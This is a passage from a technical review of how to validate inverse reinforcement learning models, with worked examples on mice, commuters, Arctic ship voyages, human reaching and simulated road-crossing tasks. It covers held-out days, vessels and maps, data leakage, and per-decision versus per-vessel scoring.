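The largest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the bias is about 0.015 nats. If the correlation were only 0.5, the bias would be about 0.033 nats.

Zhu and colleagues found that their model clearly outperformed dynamic IRL. They describe ten runs only for their own model, which may have helped it. But they ran dynamic IRL with the settings that Ashwood and colleagues had found to work best, and those settings had also been chosen on held-out excursions. It is hard to say which model gained more from these choices.

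This problem would remain if the test set contained only new mice. Random starting points can be compared without separate validation data by keeping the run with the highest likelihood on the fitted data, since that is what the algorithm is designed to maximise. Choosing settings such as the number of modes still requires separate validation data.

### Holding out whole sessions

Zhu and colleagues also analysed repeated sessions in which thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly 75% of the time, the water moved to the other spout. Nine mice completed 64 sessions in total, at least seven each, with about 87 choices per session. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, keeping each session whole.

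They used these folds to decide how many past choices and outcomes the state should include. Each past trial has four possible combinations of choice and outcome, so three trials give 64 states and five give 1,024. The held-out score was highest with three trials. Holding out random choices instead might have favoured a longer history, since a detailed record of recent trials can help a model identify the session it came from.

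This split measures how well the reward predicts another session from a known mouse. It gives a nearly clean answer, but the researchers again selected runs by their performance, and they started each mouse's individual fit from a joint fit to all the mice. Unless the joint fit left out the same sessions, the starting point already contained information about the test data. The folds also ignored session order, so later sessions could help predict earlier ones.

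### Personal rewards on a new day

People's sessions differ for many of the same reasons. A commuter may be tired on Monday, late on Tuesday and more familiar with the roads by Friday. All trips on the same day share the commuter's mood, the weather and the traffic, so they are dependent even when they are hours apart.

The effect on a personal reward depends on how stable people are. Let person $i$'s estimated dislike of tolls on day $j$ be

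$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the person's lasting preference, $d_{ij}$ is that day's deviation from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the error from having only a few trips. If the three parts are independent, the correlation between estimates from two days, known as the *test–retest correlation*, is

$$R = \frac{V_\mu}{V_\mu + V_d + V_e}$$

where each $V$ is the variance of that part. Suppose $V_\mu = 1$, $V_d = 2$ and $V_e = 0.5$, so $R = 0.29$. The analyst wants to know whether to use the person's own estimate or the average for everyone. The table gives the expected squared error of each, compared with the person's true weight on the test day.

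| Test data | Personal estimate | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Other trips on the fitted day | $V_e$ = 0.5 | $V_\mu + V_d$ = 3 |
| A new day, after fitting one day | $2V_d + V_e$ = 4.5 | $V_\mu + V_d$ = 3 |
| A new day, after fitting five days | $V_d + (V_d+V_e)/5$ = 2.5 | $V_\mu + V_d$ = 3 |

For small errors, the loss in log-likelihood is roughly proportional to these numbers. Personal rewards fitted to one day of data predict that same day far better than the general reward does, but they predict a new day worse. The personal estimate predicts new days better if $R > 1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of days in the fit, so the correlation must exceed 0.5 with one day of data but only about 0.17 with five.

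But a test–retest correlation can't replace a held-out day. If everyone dislikes tolls equally, $V_\mu$ is zero and so is the correlation, even if nobody's preference ever changes. If everyone's dislike falls by the same amount between two sessions, the correlation stays the same, but a reward fitted to the first session will predict the second badly.

The Mobidrive travel diary and the Pittsburgh taxi data would both allow a proper test, because they follow the same people for weeks. An analyst could hold out whole days of a person's data and keep that person's other days in the training data.

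### Detecting a reward that changes

Holding out days at random can show that behaviour differs between days, but not whether it shifts in one direction over time. Suppose three drivers each record ten days with many choices between a toll bridge and an old bridge. The first driver's log-odds of choosing the toll bridge are always +1. The second's alternate between +1 and −1 from day to day, depending on mood. The third's are −1 for the first five days and +1 for the last five. For each driver, the analyst fits one probability to all the training days.

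| Driver | Leave out each day in turn | Fit days 1–5, test days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Alternating moods | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Lasting change | −0.72 | −1.04 |

Leaving out one day at a time gives the second and third drivers the same score, because the order of the days doesn't affect the result. Only the chronological split, which is leave-future-out testing with days as the unit, distinguishes them. Randomly holding out trips could hide both patterns, because a model with a separate weight for each day could learn that day's preference from its other trips and would score −0.58 on all three drivers.

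A low chronological score could also result from bad luck, or from fitting on only five days instead of nine. To check, the analyst can compare it with the scores from every other way of dividing the ten days into two halves, fitting on each half and testing on the other. There are 126 divisions, including the chronological one, so if the order of the days made no difference, the chronological division would have a 1 in 126 (0.8%) chance of scoring worst. This takes 252 fits, which is practical for a reward with a few weights but not for the route-choice models that take hours each to fit.

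Animals' behaviour changes often enough to justify the effort. Pillow notes in *New methods for tracking and control of dynamic animal behavior during learning* that standard analyses of training data often treat behaviour as fixed. Ke and colleagues found a trend even within single recordings of mice in an empty arena. Modes that reward pausing became more common towards the end, which fits earlier evidence that the mice gradually slow down. People's behaviour may change over months, and the Arctic ship study includes a test on later months.

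A model can score poorly on later sessions even if the person's preferences haven't changed, because the toll may have gone up or roadworks may have closed a lane. Demonstrators who are still learning are a particular problem for IRL, because most models are fitted as if the demonstrator already knows the map. If a commuter hasn't yet discovered the back road, the fitted reward will make it look as though they dislike back roads. Ke and colleagues justify the assumption for the labyrinth on the grounds that the mice began taking the best route to the water within the first hour. But if their segments are spread evenly over the night, about 34 of the 238 come from that hour. Fitting the later hours and testing on the first would show how much the inferred reward depends on the mouse knowing its way around.

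## Splitting by demonstrator: ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic

Holding out a commuter's Friday leaves Monday to Thursday in the training data, so a model can still score well by fitting that commuter's habits. A split by demonstrator removes the person's whole record from the training data. *Does Latent Context Help?* splits ship voyages this way, treating each vessel as one demonstrator.

### Voyages on a hexagonal map

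Ships report their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System. The researchers collected these reports from cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic for July to October of each year from 2016 to 2024, which gave them 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 km wide, and recorded each voyage as a path from cell to cell. At each step, a vessel can stay where it is or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells, and the actions do not include speed.

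The state has 20 features. Five describe that month's conditions, including wind, waves and ice. Six give the vessel's position and the distance and direction to its goal. The other nine are fixed attributes of the vessel from a ship registry.

The study compares three reward models. The first, maximum causal entropy IRL, is linear and works like the commute example, with a soft-optimal policy and a single set of weights shared by all vessels. The second, adversarial IRL (AIRL), is nonlinear and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. It trains a policy to produce realistic moves and trains the network to tell those moves from recorded ones. The network's output serves as the reward, which all vessels also share.

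The third model, PEMIRL, gives each vessel its own version of the nonlinear reward. It adds a latent variable of eight numbers, which another network infers from a few of the vessel's voyages. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced PEMIRL in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* for simulated tasks such as mazes and robotic pushing. In those tasks, the demonstrations have different hidden goals, and the model can infer the reward for a new goal from a single demonstration.

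PEMIRL differs from the linear model in both its network and its latent variable, so comparing only these two models could not show which difference mattered. Adding AIRL to the comparison separates their effects, because AIRL has the same kind of network and training budget as PEMIRL but no latent variable.

### Forty-one new vessels

| Set | Vessels | Voyages | Vessels also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
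| Training | 134 | 1,939 | – |
| Validation | 20 | 246 | None |
| Test | 41 | 833 | None |
| Later months | 39 | 168 | 32 |

Saeb and colleagues recommended this kind of split for diagnosing new patients. But splitting by vessel may not separate the people who steer. The paper notes that a small number of ice navigators hold the expertise in these waters, and if one of them guided both a training vessel and a test vessel, that person's decisions would appear in both sets.

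PEMIRL needs some of a test vessel's voyages to infer that vessel's latent variable, so the researchers set aside three *support* voyages per test vessel. They scored every model on the same 62,127 decisions from the remaining voyages.

| Model | Per decision | Per vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | −1.757 | −1.852 |
| Nonlinear, shared (AIRL) | −1.492 | −1.441 |
| Nonlinear, with latent variable (PEMIRL) | −1.620 | −1.621 |

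Uniform choice scores −1.90 per decision. AIRL, which uses a nonlinear reward and no personal information, gains 0.27 nats per decision over the linear model. PEMIRL adds a latent variable and gains only 0.14, so the latent variable loses 0.13 nats. If PEMIRL were compared with the linear model alone, its gain would look like a success for personal rewards.

### Per decision or per vessel

In the per-decision average, a vessel with 3,000 scored moves counts 30 times as much as a vessel with 100, while in the per-vessel average they count equally. If vessel $v$ has $n_v$ decisions with a mean score of $s_v$, the difference between the two averages is

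$$\bar s_{\text{decision}} - \bar s_{\text{vessel}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_v, s_v)}{\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the mean number of decisions per vessel and the covariance is across vessels. The averages agree when a vessel's score is unrelated to the length of its record. For the linear model the difference is +0.095, so it predicted vessels with long records better than those with short ones. For AIRL it is −0.051, which means the opposite. AIRL's advantage over the linear model is therefore 0.27 nats per decision but 0.41 per vessel. The paper's abstract expresses the larger gap as a 50.9% improvement, which is the ratio of the two geometric mean probabilities, $e^{0.411}$, minus one.

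Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, describe the same choice in medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. An average over participants can differ from an average over clusters when outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size (*informative cluster size*). In one trial they reanalysed, the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on how they defined the average effect. For ships, the per-decision score suits someone forecasting traffic as a whole, and the per-vessel score suits someone predicting the next new vessel.

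The per-vessel average is more sensitive to a few extreme vessels with short records. On its worst vessel the linear model scored −5.04, far below chance, while AIRL scored −1.51. That vessel adds 3.53/41, or 0.09 nats, to the per-vessel gap, about a fifth of the total. The rest of the gap is spread across many vessels, with AIRL doing better on 36 of the 41. If the two models were equally good and the vessels independent, AIRL would do better on at least 36 vessels about 4 times in 10 million. The paper's error bars, of 0.01 to 0.04 nats per decision, describe variation between three training runs, so they do not replace standard errors grouped by vessel.

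### Do the vessels have hidden preferences?

The study concludes that observable conditions explain most of the differences between vessels, partly because PEMIRL's latent variable largely repeated information already available to AIRL. A linear regression could predict the nine registry attributes from the latent variable with an $R^2$ of 0.63. The variable did affect the reward, since varying it alone changed the reward 60% as much as varying the state and action. When the researchers hid the nine attributes from all three models to give the latent variable something to contribute, PEMIRL still performed worse than AIRL, at −1.573 against −1.447 per decision.

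AIRL itself scored slightly better without the attributes than with them (−1.447 against −1.492). The difference is within the variation between training runs, so it may be noise. If it is real, it resembles the Black Friday case, in which details that nearly identified 100 customers did not help predict new ones. A random split of voyages would probably have favoured keeping the attributes, because it would have put the same vessels on both sides of the split.

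Hiding the attributes also lowered the linear model's score, from −1.757 to −1.896, which is about chance. The paper argues that the attributes cannot affect this model's choices, because they add the same constant to the reward at every step of a voyage, and the constant cancels out of $Q - V$. It would cancel if every possible route had the same number of steps, but the model fixes the value of the goal at zero, so a longer route includes the constant more times. In the commute example, subtracting 1 from the reward of every action lowers the probability of the main road from 0.713 to 0.477, because that route takes two actions and the back road takes one. Even a shared linear reward can therefore make some kinds of vessel sail more directly than others, as long as the relevant attributes are in the state.

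A more serious doubt is whether PEMIRL would have found hidden preferences if they existed. The researchers simulated vessels with two hidden habits, each favouring different compass directions. A policy that knew each vessel's true habit beat a shared policy by 0.133 nats per decision, so there was something to find. PEMIRL's latent variable did not separate the two groups at all, and the model scored −1.600 against −1.480 for AIRL. In another simulation, with no hidden styles, PEMIRL trailed AIRL by 0.093 nats. Much of its 0.13-nat deficit on the real voyages may therefore be a cost of training a more complicated model. (The simulations used one training run and ten test vessels, so the sizes are rough.)

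The implementation affected scores more than the latent variable did. Yu and colleagues' original code scored −1.288 on the Arctic voyages, better than AIRL. But that code also trains its policy to imitate recorded moves directly, and a model trained only to imitate them scored −1.26. In a replication on 603 vessels in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, AIRL again came first (−1.285), but PEMIRL came last (−1.422), behind the linear model (−1.366). The paper describes this as the same order as in the Arctic, although PEMIRL was second there.

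The results give good reason not to use this latent variable for these ships, but they are weaker evidence that their crews have no hidden preferences.

### New vessels on known routes

None of the 41 test vessels appear in the training data, but their routes may. The researchers described each voyage by its straightness, turning, average speed, variation in speed and time spent nearly stationary. They grouped voyages by vessel and by route (origin and destination), and for each grouping divided the variance between groups by the variance within them. The ratio was 2.45 for routes and 0.83 for vessels, so two voyages on the same route tend to be more alike than two voyages by the same ship.

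The figure for vessels is an average over the five descriptors, and speed accounts for most of it. The ratio is 2.47 for average speed but only 0.38 for turning and 0.14 for straightness. The models predict direction, not speed, so the likelihood measures the behaviour in which the vessels differ least. This could explain why personal rewards helped so little.

To check whether vessels differed only because they sailed different routes, the researchers subtracted each route's average from its voyages. The ratio for vessels fell from 1.03 to 0.23. Some of that fall is automatic, because if only one vessel sails a route, subtracting the route's average also removes that vessel's habits. The check covers only 330 voyages, on 82 routes with at least three voyages each. If those are all the routes of that size, the ratio of 2.45 comes from about a tenth of the data at most.

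Whether familiar routes count as leakage depends on the intended use. A tool that predicts new ships on established routes can learn from other ships' tracks on those routes, and the vessel split allows this too. But the paper's introduction describes corridors that were closed by ice a decade ago and now carry commercial traffic. A tool for such a corridor would have no earlier tracks to learn from, and a vessel split does not keep the test routes out of the training data.

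A *route-disjoint* split would test this by putting all voyages between the same two places, in either direction, on the same side. As with taxi trips, an analyst should match the places by zone. A stricter version would hold out every voyage to a given port or region, since different routes can share a channel.

The Shanghai taxi study, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, divided 24,470 trips at random into five folds for its main comparison. The trips had only 664 destinations, an average of 37 trips each, so most destinations appear in both the training and test folds. Three neural models, including one that imitates drivers' turns without inferring a reward, beat the traditional route-choice models. The study then tested the models on destinations that never appeared in training. The IRL model still came first and could beat the traditional models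 after training on only 100 trips. The imitation model did much worse than all the others when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, and needed 10,000 to catch up with IRL.

Tran and colleagues caution that success on new destinations does not prove that the same reward would hold in another city or under another transport policy. They also recommend measuring a dataset by its scarce independent units, such as travellers, days and destinations. For a claim about new Arctic routes, the relevant unit would be the separate routes in the test set, because 41 vessels could all be sailing the same few.

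### Why the later-months test does not isolate time

The study's other test uses voyages from later months than the training data. The models ranked in the same order as before. AIRL scored −1.47 per decision and −1.42 per vessel, both 0.02 nats better than on the 41 test vessels, while the score for uniform choice was almost unchanged at −1.91.

This comparison does not establish that the reward stays accurate over time, because the two tests differ in both vessels and months. In this test, 32 of the 39 vessels were already in the training data, whereas all the vessels in the main test were new. The score would rise by 0.02 nats if familiarity with a vessel added 0.10 and the passage of time subtracted 0.08, but also if familiarity added 0.02 and time had no effect. AIRL has no vessel identifier, but its nine registry attributes could come close to identifying a vessel.

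To isolate the effect of time, an analyst would compare later voyages with earlier ones also left out of training, using vessels equally represented in the training data. The study may already have the data for this, since AIRL and PEMIRL used only 1,000 of the 1,939 training voyages. The other 939 could supply unseen earlier voyages by known vessels. Scoring the seven new vessels separately and comparing them with the 41 test vessels would give a second, noisy estimate of the effect.

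The later-months test set is also small. It averages only 4.3 voyages per vessel, and setting aside three support voyages per vessel leaves 8,508 of its 17,411 decisions for scoring.

Choosing support voyages at random can also let later voyages help predict earlier ones. The researchers therefore repeated the main test with each vessel's earliest voyages as support, and PEMIRL still performed worse than AIRL.

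### Three ways to score a new demonstrator

A shared reward gives a new vessel the same score whether or not the analyst knows anything about its past. With an adapted reward, the analyst first uses some support voyages to estimate the vessel's own reward. A third option uses no support voyages but accounts for differences between vessels by averaging the likelihood over the population of possible rewards.

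Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, give the formulas that separate the second option from the third. Let $y_j$ be the recorded actions of vessel $j$ out of $J$, $\omega$ the parameters that all vessels share, and $\zeta_j$ the latent variable of vessel $j$. The *conditional likelihood* takes each vessel's latent variable as given:

$$f_c(y \mid \omega, \zeta) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} f_c(y_j \mid \omega, \zeta_j)$$

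The *marginal likelihood* averages over the values that the latent variable could take:

$$f_m(y \mid \omega, \psi) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \int f_c(y_j \mid \omega, \zeta_j)\, g(\zeta_j \mid \psi)\, d\zeta_j$$

where $g$ is the distribution of the latent variable across the population and $\psi$ its parameters. Merkle and colleagues show that each formula goes with a different split. The conditional likelihood suits new observations from groups already in the data, and corresponds to leaving out one observation at a time. The marginal likelihood suits new groups, and corresponds to leaving out a whole group.

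Choosing between the marginal and conditional likelihoods can reverse a ranking. Merkle and colleagues compared nine models of the test scores of 295 Dutch students in four groups. The models ranged from ones with separate parameters for each group to ones that shared most parameters across groups. The researchers estimated each model's predictive error with both likelihoods. The model in which the groups shared averages and most other parameters ranked best with the marginal likelihood but was one of the two worst with the conditional likelihood. They add that several popular programs compute the conditional version by default, often without the user realising it.

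The errand example can show how the three scores relate if the hidden influence belongs to the driver instead of the trip. Half of all drivers favour a toll bridge and half favour an old bridge, and each driver picks the favoured one with probability 0.881. The analyst sees some support choices by a new driver and then scores the next choice. The table gives the expected log-likelihood of that choice.

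| Method | No support | One choice | Three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Adapt to the likelier type | – | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Average over both types | −0.69 | −0.51 | −0.41 |

Knowing the driver's type for certain would again give −0.37. Adapting to a single type does slightly worse than averaging, because the support choices sometimes suggest the wrong type and the model then makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

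With no support, averaging across types gives the same score as the shared reward on the first choice, but not on a whole sequence. If a driver takes the toll bridge four times in a row, the shared reward gives the sequence a probability of $0.5^4$, or 0.06, while the marginal likelihood is ½(0.881⁴ + 0.119⁴), or 0.30. The marginal likelihood equals the product of four successive predictions, 0.50, 0.79, 0.87 and 0.88, each based on the choices before it. Averaging across types separately at each choice would give 0.06 again, so the analyst must multiply each type's probabilities over the driver's choices, then average across types.

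The Arctic study reports shared scores for the linear model and AIRL and an adapted score for PEMIRL, but no marginal score. An analyst could approximate one from the trained model. Yu and colleagues represent the population by drawing a recorded demonstration and inferring its latent variable. With $K$ latent values $m_1,\dots,m_K$ drawn in this way from the training vessels, the marginal score of a test record is

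$$\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, m_k)$$

With $K$ draws, this score can fall below that of the best-fitting draw by at most $\log K$ in total. For 100 draws, the limit is 4.6 nats, or 0.003 per decision for a test vessel with the average of about 1,500 scored decisions. For a single voyage of 85 decisions, the difference could be up to 0.05 per decision. The analyst has to state whether the latent variable is constant for a vessel or drawn again for each voyage, since the two assumptions give different scores.

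Earlier moves in the same voyage were far more useful than other voyages by the same vessel. A recurrent neural network that uses the voyage so far scored −0.82 per decision, compared with −1.26 for the imitation model that uses only the current state. Part of this gain may come from the map, which allows moves in only six directions. A ship on a steady course between two of these directions has to alternate between them, so its last few moves reveal its course but nothing about its preferences.

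### Realistic routes and new agents

The likelihood ranking did not hold when the researchers tested the rewards in two other ways. They first generated complete routes from each reward and compared them with the real ones. They then froze each reward, trained a policy on it from scratch without access to recorded voyages, and counted how often the agent reached its goal within 512 steps.

| Reward | Log-likelihood per decision | Route length (real = 1) | New agent reached goal |
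|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.757 | 0.77 | 17.5% |
| AIRL | −1.492 | 12 to 14 | 59.1% |
| PEMIRL | −1.620 | 12 to 14 | 59.2% |

The linear reward had the worst likelihood but gave by far the most realistic routes. Their Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on one route lies from the other route, was 45.6 km, or about seven cells. In the six examples that the paper maps, these routes follow the right corridor but stop before the goal. The two nonlinear rewards are better for training new agents. Agents trained on the linear reward reached the goal 38.5% of the time at their best, then got worse with further training as they learned to loiter in cells with high rewards. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal 8.9% of the time, so the linear reward is not much better than chance in this test.

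Likelihood can miss these failures because it scores one move at a time, always from a position that a real ship reached. A generated route continues from wherever its own earlier moves led. If a reward slightly favors wandering over arriving, the model can still predict most recorded moves well, since recorded ships rarely wander.

The likelihoods of the nonlinear models also seem to measure the policies trained alongside the rewards more than the rewards. The policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward reached the goal 4.2% of the time, while new agents trained on that reward reached it 59.2% of the time. Holding out more vessels would not make the three rankings agree, because the tests measure different properties of the same rewards.

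### Two people reaching for a bar

Many studies of human movement have far fewer demonstrators than the Arctic data. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) inferred which of seven costs, such as joint acceleration and energy, a person minimises when reaching for a vertical bar. Each subject reached 20 times from each of five starting postures. For each posture, the researchers fitted the cost weights to ten randomly chosen trials by one subject, then tested them on that subject's other ten trials and on all 20 trials by a second subject.

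They also varied how often the weights could change during a reach. Errors are in degrees of joint angle, averaged over the five postures.

| Sets of weights per reach | Fitted trials | Same person, held-out trials | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.41 | 10.88 | 11.45 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 7.71 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 5.60 | 7.02 | 8.19 |

With six sets of weights, the error is almost the same for the other person as for the held-out trials. With eight, it is 1.2 degrees higher. Going from six sets to eight improved the predictions for the person in the fit but worsened them for the other, so the best model depends on which test is used. This would be expected if the extra weights captured personal habits, but with a single test subject, differences this small could easily be chance. The change in error also varied a lot by posture. With eight sets, the error from the first posture doubled from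 4.2 to 8.5 degrees on the other person, while the error from the third fell slightly.

Two people are enough to show that weights learned from one person can work for another. Letting the weights change during the reach also reduced the second person's error, from 11.45 to 7.87 degrees, so the benefit was not specific to the first person. But a sample of two is too small to show how much people vary. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of a cost weight across people would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, even if the weights were normally distributed and measured without error.

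One test subject also cannot rule out a large minority who move differently. If a quarter of people used quite different weights, a randomly chosen test subject would still be typical three times out of four. Mehrdad and colleagues urge caution for this reason. They used two of the 20 subjects in the dataset. Testing on each of the 20 in turn, with the weights fitted to the other 19, would give 20 separate errors, and a random group of 20 would have only about a 0.3% chance of including no one from a minority that size.

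## Splitting by environment: road-crossing maps that all participants share

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* tests on familiar people in new environments, whereas the Arctic test set had new vessels on routes that may have been familiar. In one task, 52 people crossed simulated roads on foot. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated three-lane highway.

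*A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior* (Jeong and Ahn, 2026) describes the crossing task. A player has 30 seconds to cross every road on a map, earns points for progress and for finishing early, and loses points if a car hits them. Cautious players use the crosswalks, where cars give way, and risk-takers jaywalk. Jeong and Ahn trained a separate reward model for each of 309 participants, and the foresight study also fits each person separately.

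Its model, SC-AIRL, extends the adversarial IRL (AIRL) used on the ships. For each person, it learns one reward and four policies with different planning horizons. In the crossing task, each policy uses the total reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps plus a learned estimate of all later reward. A small network, the router, weights the four policies according to the current state, and their weighted average predicts the next action.

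### Other people's solutions to the same map

All 52 people played the same 40 maps, plus about 72 other episodes each. Suppose an analyst fitted one reward to everybody and withheld a random fifth of the 2,080 episodes on shared maps. For each held-out episode, the fitted data would include about 41 of the other 51 people's episodes on the same map. If a gap in the traffic opens on the left of the third road after eight seconds, most of those people will have gone left. A flexible model could learn this pattern from the time remaining and the positions of the cars, but that pattern would be no help on another map.

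The researchers instead withheld eight whole maps and, on the highway, four of the 22 traffic scenarios. This keeps everyone's solutions to those maps out of the training data, but each person had a separate model, so other people's solutions could not have leaked in anyway. In the crossing task, each person has only one held-out episode per map, so withholding random episodes would have prevented leakage about as well. On the highway, each person has eight held-out episodes on four scenarios, or two per scenario on average, so a random split could put one drive in the training data and another drive of the same scenario in the test data.

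To choose the held-out maps, the researchers divided the maps into quartiles by the participants' success rate, selected from within the quartiles, and balanced the selection on episode length. For the highway, they also balanced it on the rates of crashing and running out of fuel. A purely random draw would have had an 8% chance of missing all ten of the hardest crossing maps and a 25% to 33% chance of missing the hardest quarter of the highway scenarios.

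This stratified choice uses behaviour on the held-out maps, but only to decide which maps to withhold. The researchers fixed the choice before evaluating any model, so it does not leak the answers. It makes the test maps typical of the full set, so the score describes performance on an average map and is weak evidence of performance on unusually difficult ones.

The split therefore tests how well a model predicts what people in its training data do on new maps of a similar kind. The rules, the available actions and the types of car stay the same. The model receives 113 numbers that mostly describe the time left and the nearby cars and crosswalks, so a new map largely rearranges situations from the training data. The participants' condition also stays much the same, because they played the main task in two 20-minute sessions with a five-minute break between them.

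### Predictions on the held-out maps

The table gives log-likelihoods in nats per decision and the percentage of decisions for which the model's top prediction was correct. As with the ships, direct imitation infers no reward. The last two rows are baselines calculated from the number of actions and their frequencies.

| Model | Crossing | Correct | Highway | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | −0.95 | 68.9% | −0.62 | 79.4% |
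| SC-AIRL | −1.58 | 64.7% | −1.51 | 71.8% |
| Policy weights fixed within each episode | −1.66 | 61.7% | −1.74 | 67.5% |
| One of the four policies alone | −2.11 | 61.0% | −2.68 | 65.4% |
| Standard AIRL | −15.67 | 54.9% | −4.42 | 62.9% |
| Uniform choice | −1.61 | 20.0% | −1.61 | 20.0% |
| Overall action frequencies | −1.27 or better | 41.4% | −0.77 | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL has the best likelihood and accuracy of the reward-learning models on both tasks, but it beats uniform choice by only 0.03 nats on the crossing task and 0.10 on the highway. Predicting the overall action frequencies in every state would give a better likelihood. On the highway, people left their speed and lane unchanged 79.4% of the time, so always predicting "no change" would also be more accurate than SC-AIRL. On the crossing task, SC-AIRL is much more accurate than always predicting the most common action.

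Standard AIRL's log-likelihood is so low because the model is overconfident. It ranked the recorded action first on 55% of crossing decisions. To average −15.67 overall, it must have scored roughly −33 to −35 on the rest, so it gave those actions almost no probability. Averaging several policies helps because an action keeps some probability if any one of them gives it some.

This makes the likelihood a poor guide to whether foresight varies with the state. In two of the highway runs, the researchers replaced the router with constant weights fitted to the training data, and the score fell by only 0.06 nats. SC-AIRL's advantage over standard AIRL on the highway is 2.9 nats, so nearly all of it must come from other differences between the models.

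As with the ships, the scores depend on more than the inferred reward. The researchers trained the policies on that reward plus a penalty for collisions and, in the crossing task, a bonus for finishing. They then applied the trained policies to the held-out maps without computing new policies.

The error bars also don't account for the choice of maps. On the crossing task, SC-AIRL beats the version with weights fixed within each episode by 0.077 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.104. The researchers computed that interval by resampling participants while keeping the maps fixed. Everyone was tested on the same eight maps, so one odd map could shift all 52 scores together. For estimating performance on new maps, the study has only eight independent units on the crossing task and four on the highway.

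### Training maps compared with new ones

The appendix reports scores for the same crossing models on their training episodes. These scores come from one training run, in which SC-AIRL's router stopped training earlier than in the main results.

| Model | Training | New maps | Correct, training | Correct, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | −0.74 | −0.94 | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| SC-AIRL | −1.30 | −1.51 | 70.8% | 65.0% |
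| Weights fixed within each episode | −1.55 | −1.66 | 64.9% | 61.4% |
| One policy alone | −2.02 | −2.11 | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Standard AIRL | −14.19 | −15.27 | 57.0% | 54.4% |

Direct imitation and SC-AIRL lose the most accuracy on new maps, but the ranking of the methods stays the same. The drop could occur because the models were fitted to the exact actions in the training episodes or because they were trained on those maps. Separating these causes would require a held-out episode by the same person on a map used in training. The highway data may allow this, since people seem to have driven the scenarios more than once.

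The appendix reports an earlier set of runs that fitted the models to every episode and scored them on the same data. Direct imitation scored −0.32 with 88.7% accuracy, and SC-AIRL scored −1.41 with 76.8%. In the table above, direct imitation loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy on new maps, but comparing the earlier runs with the main results would suggest a loss of 20. That comparison would also be unfair to SC-AIRL, because its router trained for 10,000 steps in the earlier runs and only 500 in the main ones.

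### A setting chosen on random timesteps

To choose how long to train the router, the researchers withheld a random 20% of the training timesteps from it and kept only the training lengths at which it predicted those timesteps better than equal weights did. From these, they picked the length whose estimates of foresight agreed best across repeated training runs. This gave 500 steps for the crossing task and 600 for the highway, and they refitted the router at those lengths on all the training episodes.

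The held-out maps were not used to choose the length, so the final scores are still fair. But the length may not suit new maps, because it was chosen using withheld timesteps from the same episodes as the fitted ones, often a fraction of a second away. The reward and the four policies had also already been trained on those withheld timesteps.

Another experiment in the appendix indicates how optimistic scores on such timesteps are. When the researchers used the same kind of 20% sample to decide when to stop training the router, its score on the sample peaked at about −1.35. The resulting routers scored −1.50 on new maps, about 0.15 nats lower.

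| Router training on the crossing task | New maps | Correlation with anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the best validation score | −1.50 | −0.08 (p = 0.57) |
| 250 steps | −1.53 | −0.13 (p = 0.36) |
| 500 steps (chosen) | −1.58 | −0.30 (p = 0.03) |
| 1,000 steps | −1.68 | −0.30 (p = 0.03) |
| 10,000 steps | −2.20 | −0.34 (p = 0.01) |

The chosen training length is therefore slightly too long for predicting new maps. Leakage is probably not the main reason, because stopping at the best score on similarly leaky timesteps gave the best result in the table. The second stage matters more, because estimates of foresight tend to agree better after longer training. The first stage therefore has to rule out excessive lengths, and a test on random timesteps may be too lenient to do so.

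The last column matters because the study also reports that people with higher anxiety vary their foresight less. That correlation is close to zero for the router that predicts new maps best and becomes significant only with longer training. The finding therefore depends on the choice of training length, even though the test of prediction is clean.

A cleaner method would reserve some of the 32 remaining shared maps for choosing the length. This would require retraining the reward and policies without those maps, which would take up to 75 hours per participant on the crossing task.

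### Holding out people and maps together

A *crossed split* would test new people on new maps. Suppose each of the 52 people had exactly one episode on each of the 40 maps, and an analyst held out 10 people and 8 maps.

| | 32 fitted maps | 8 new maps |
|---|---|---|
| **42 fitted people** | 1,344 episodes for fitting | 336 |
| **10 new people** | 320 | 80 |

The model can train on only the 1,344 episodes in the first cell. If it also trained on the new people's episodes on the fitted maps, those people would no longer be new. SC-AIRL's separate models cannot make predictions for a person without data, so the analyst would need a shared reward or one of the other methods described for the ships for scoring a new demonstrator.

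To get a fair score for known people on known maps, the analyst should also set aside some of the 1,344 episodes, say a random 134, and fit the model to the other 1,210. All four scores then come from one fitted model. Let $S_{KK}$ be the score when both person and map are known, $S_{KN}$ when only the map is new, $S_{NK}$ when only the person is new, and $S_{NN}$ when both are. Then

$$\text{cost of a new map} = S_{KK} - S_{KN}$$

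$$\text{cost of a new person} = S_{KK} - S_{NK}$$

$$\text{extra cost of both} = S_{KN} + S_{NK} - S_{KK} - S_{NN}$$

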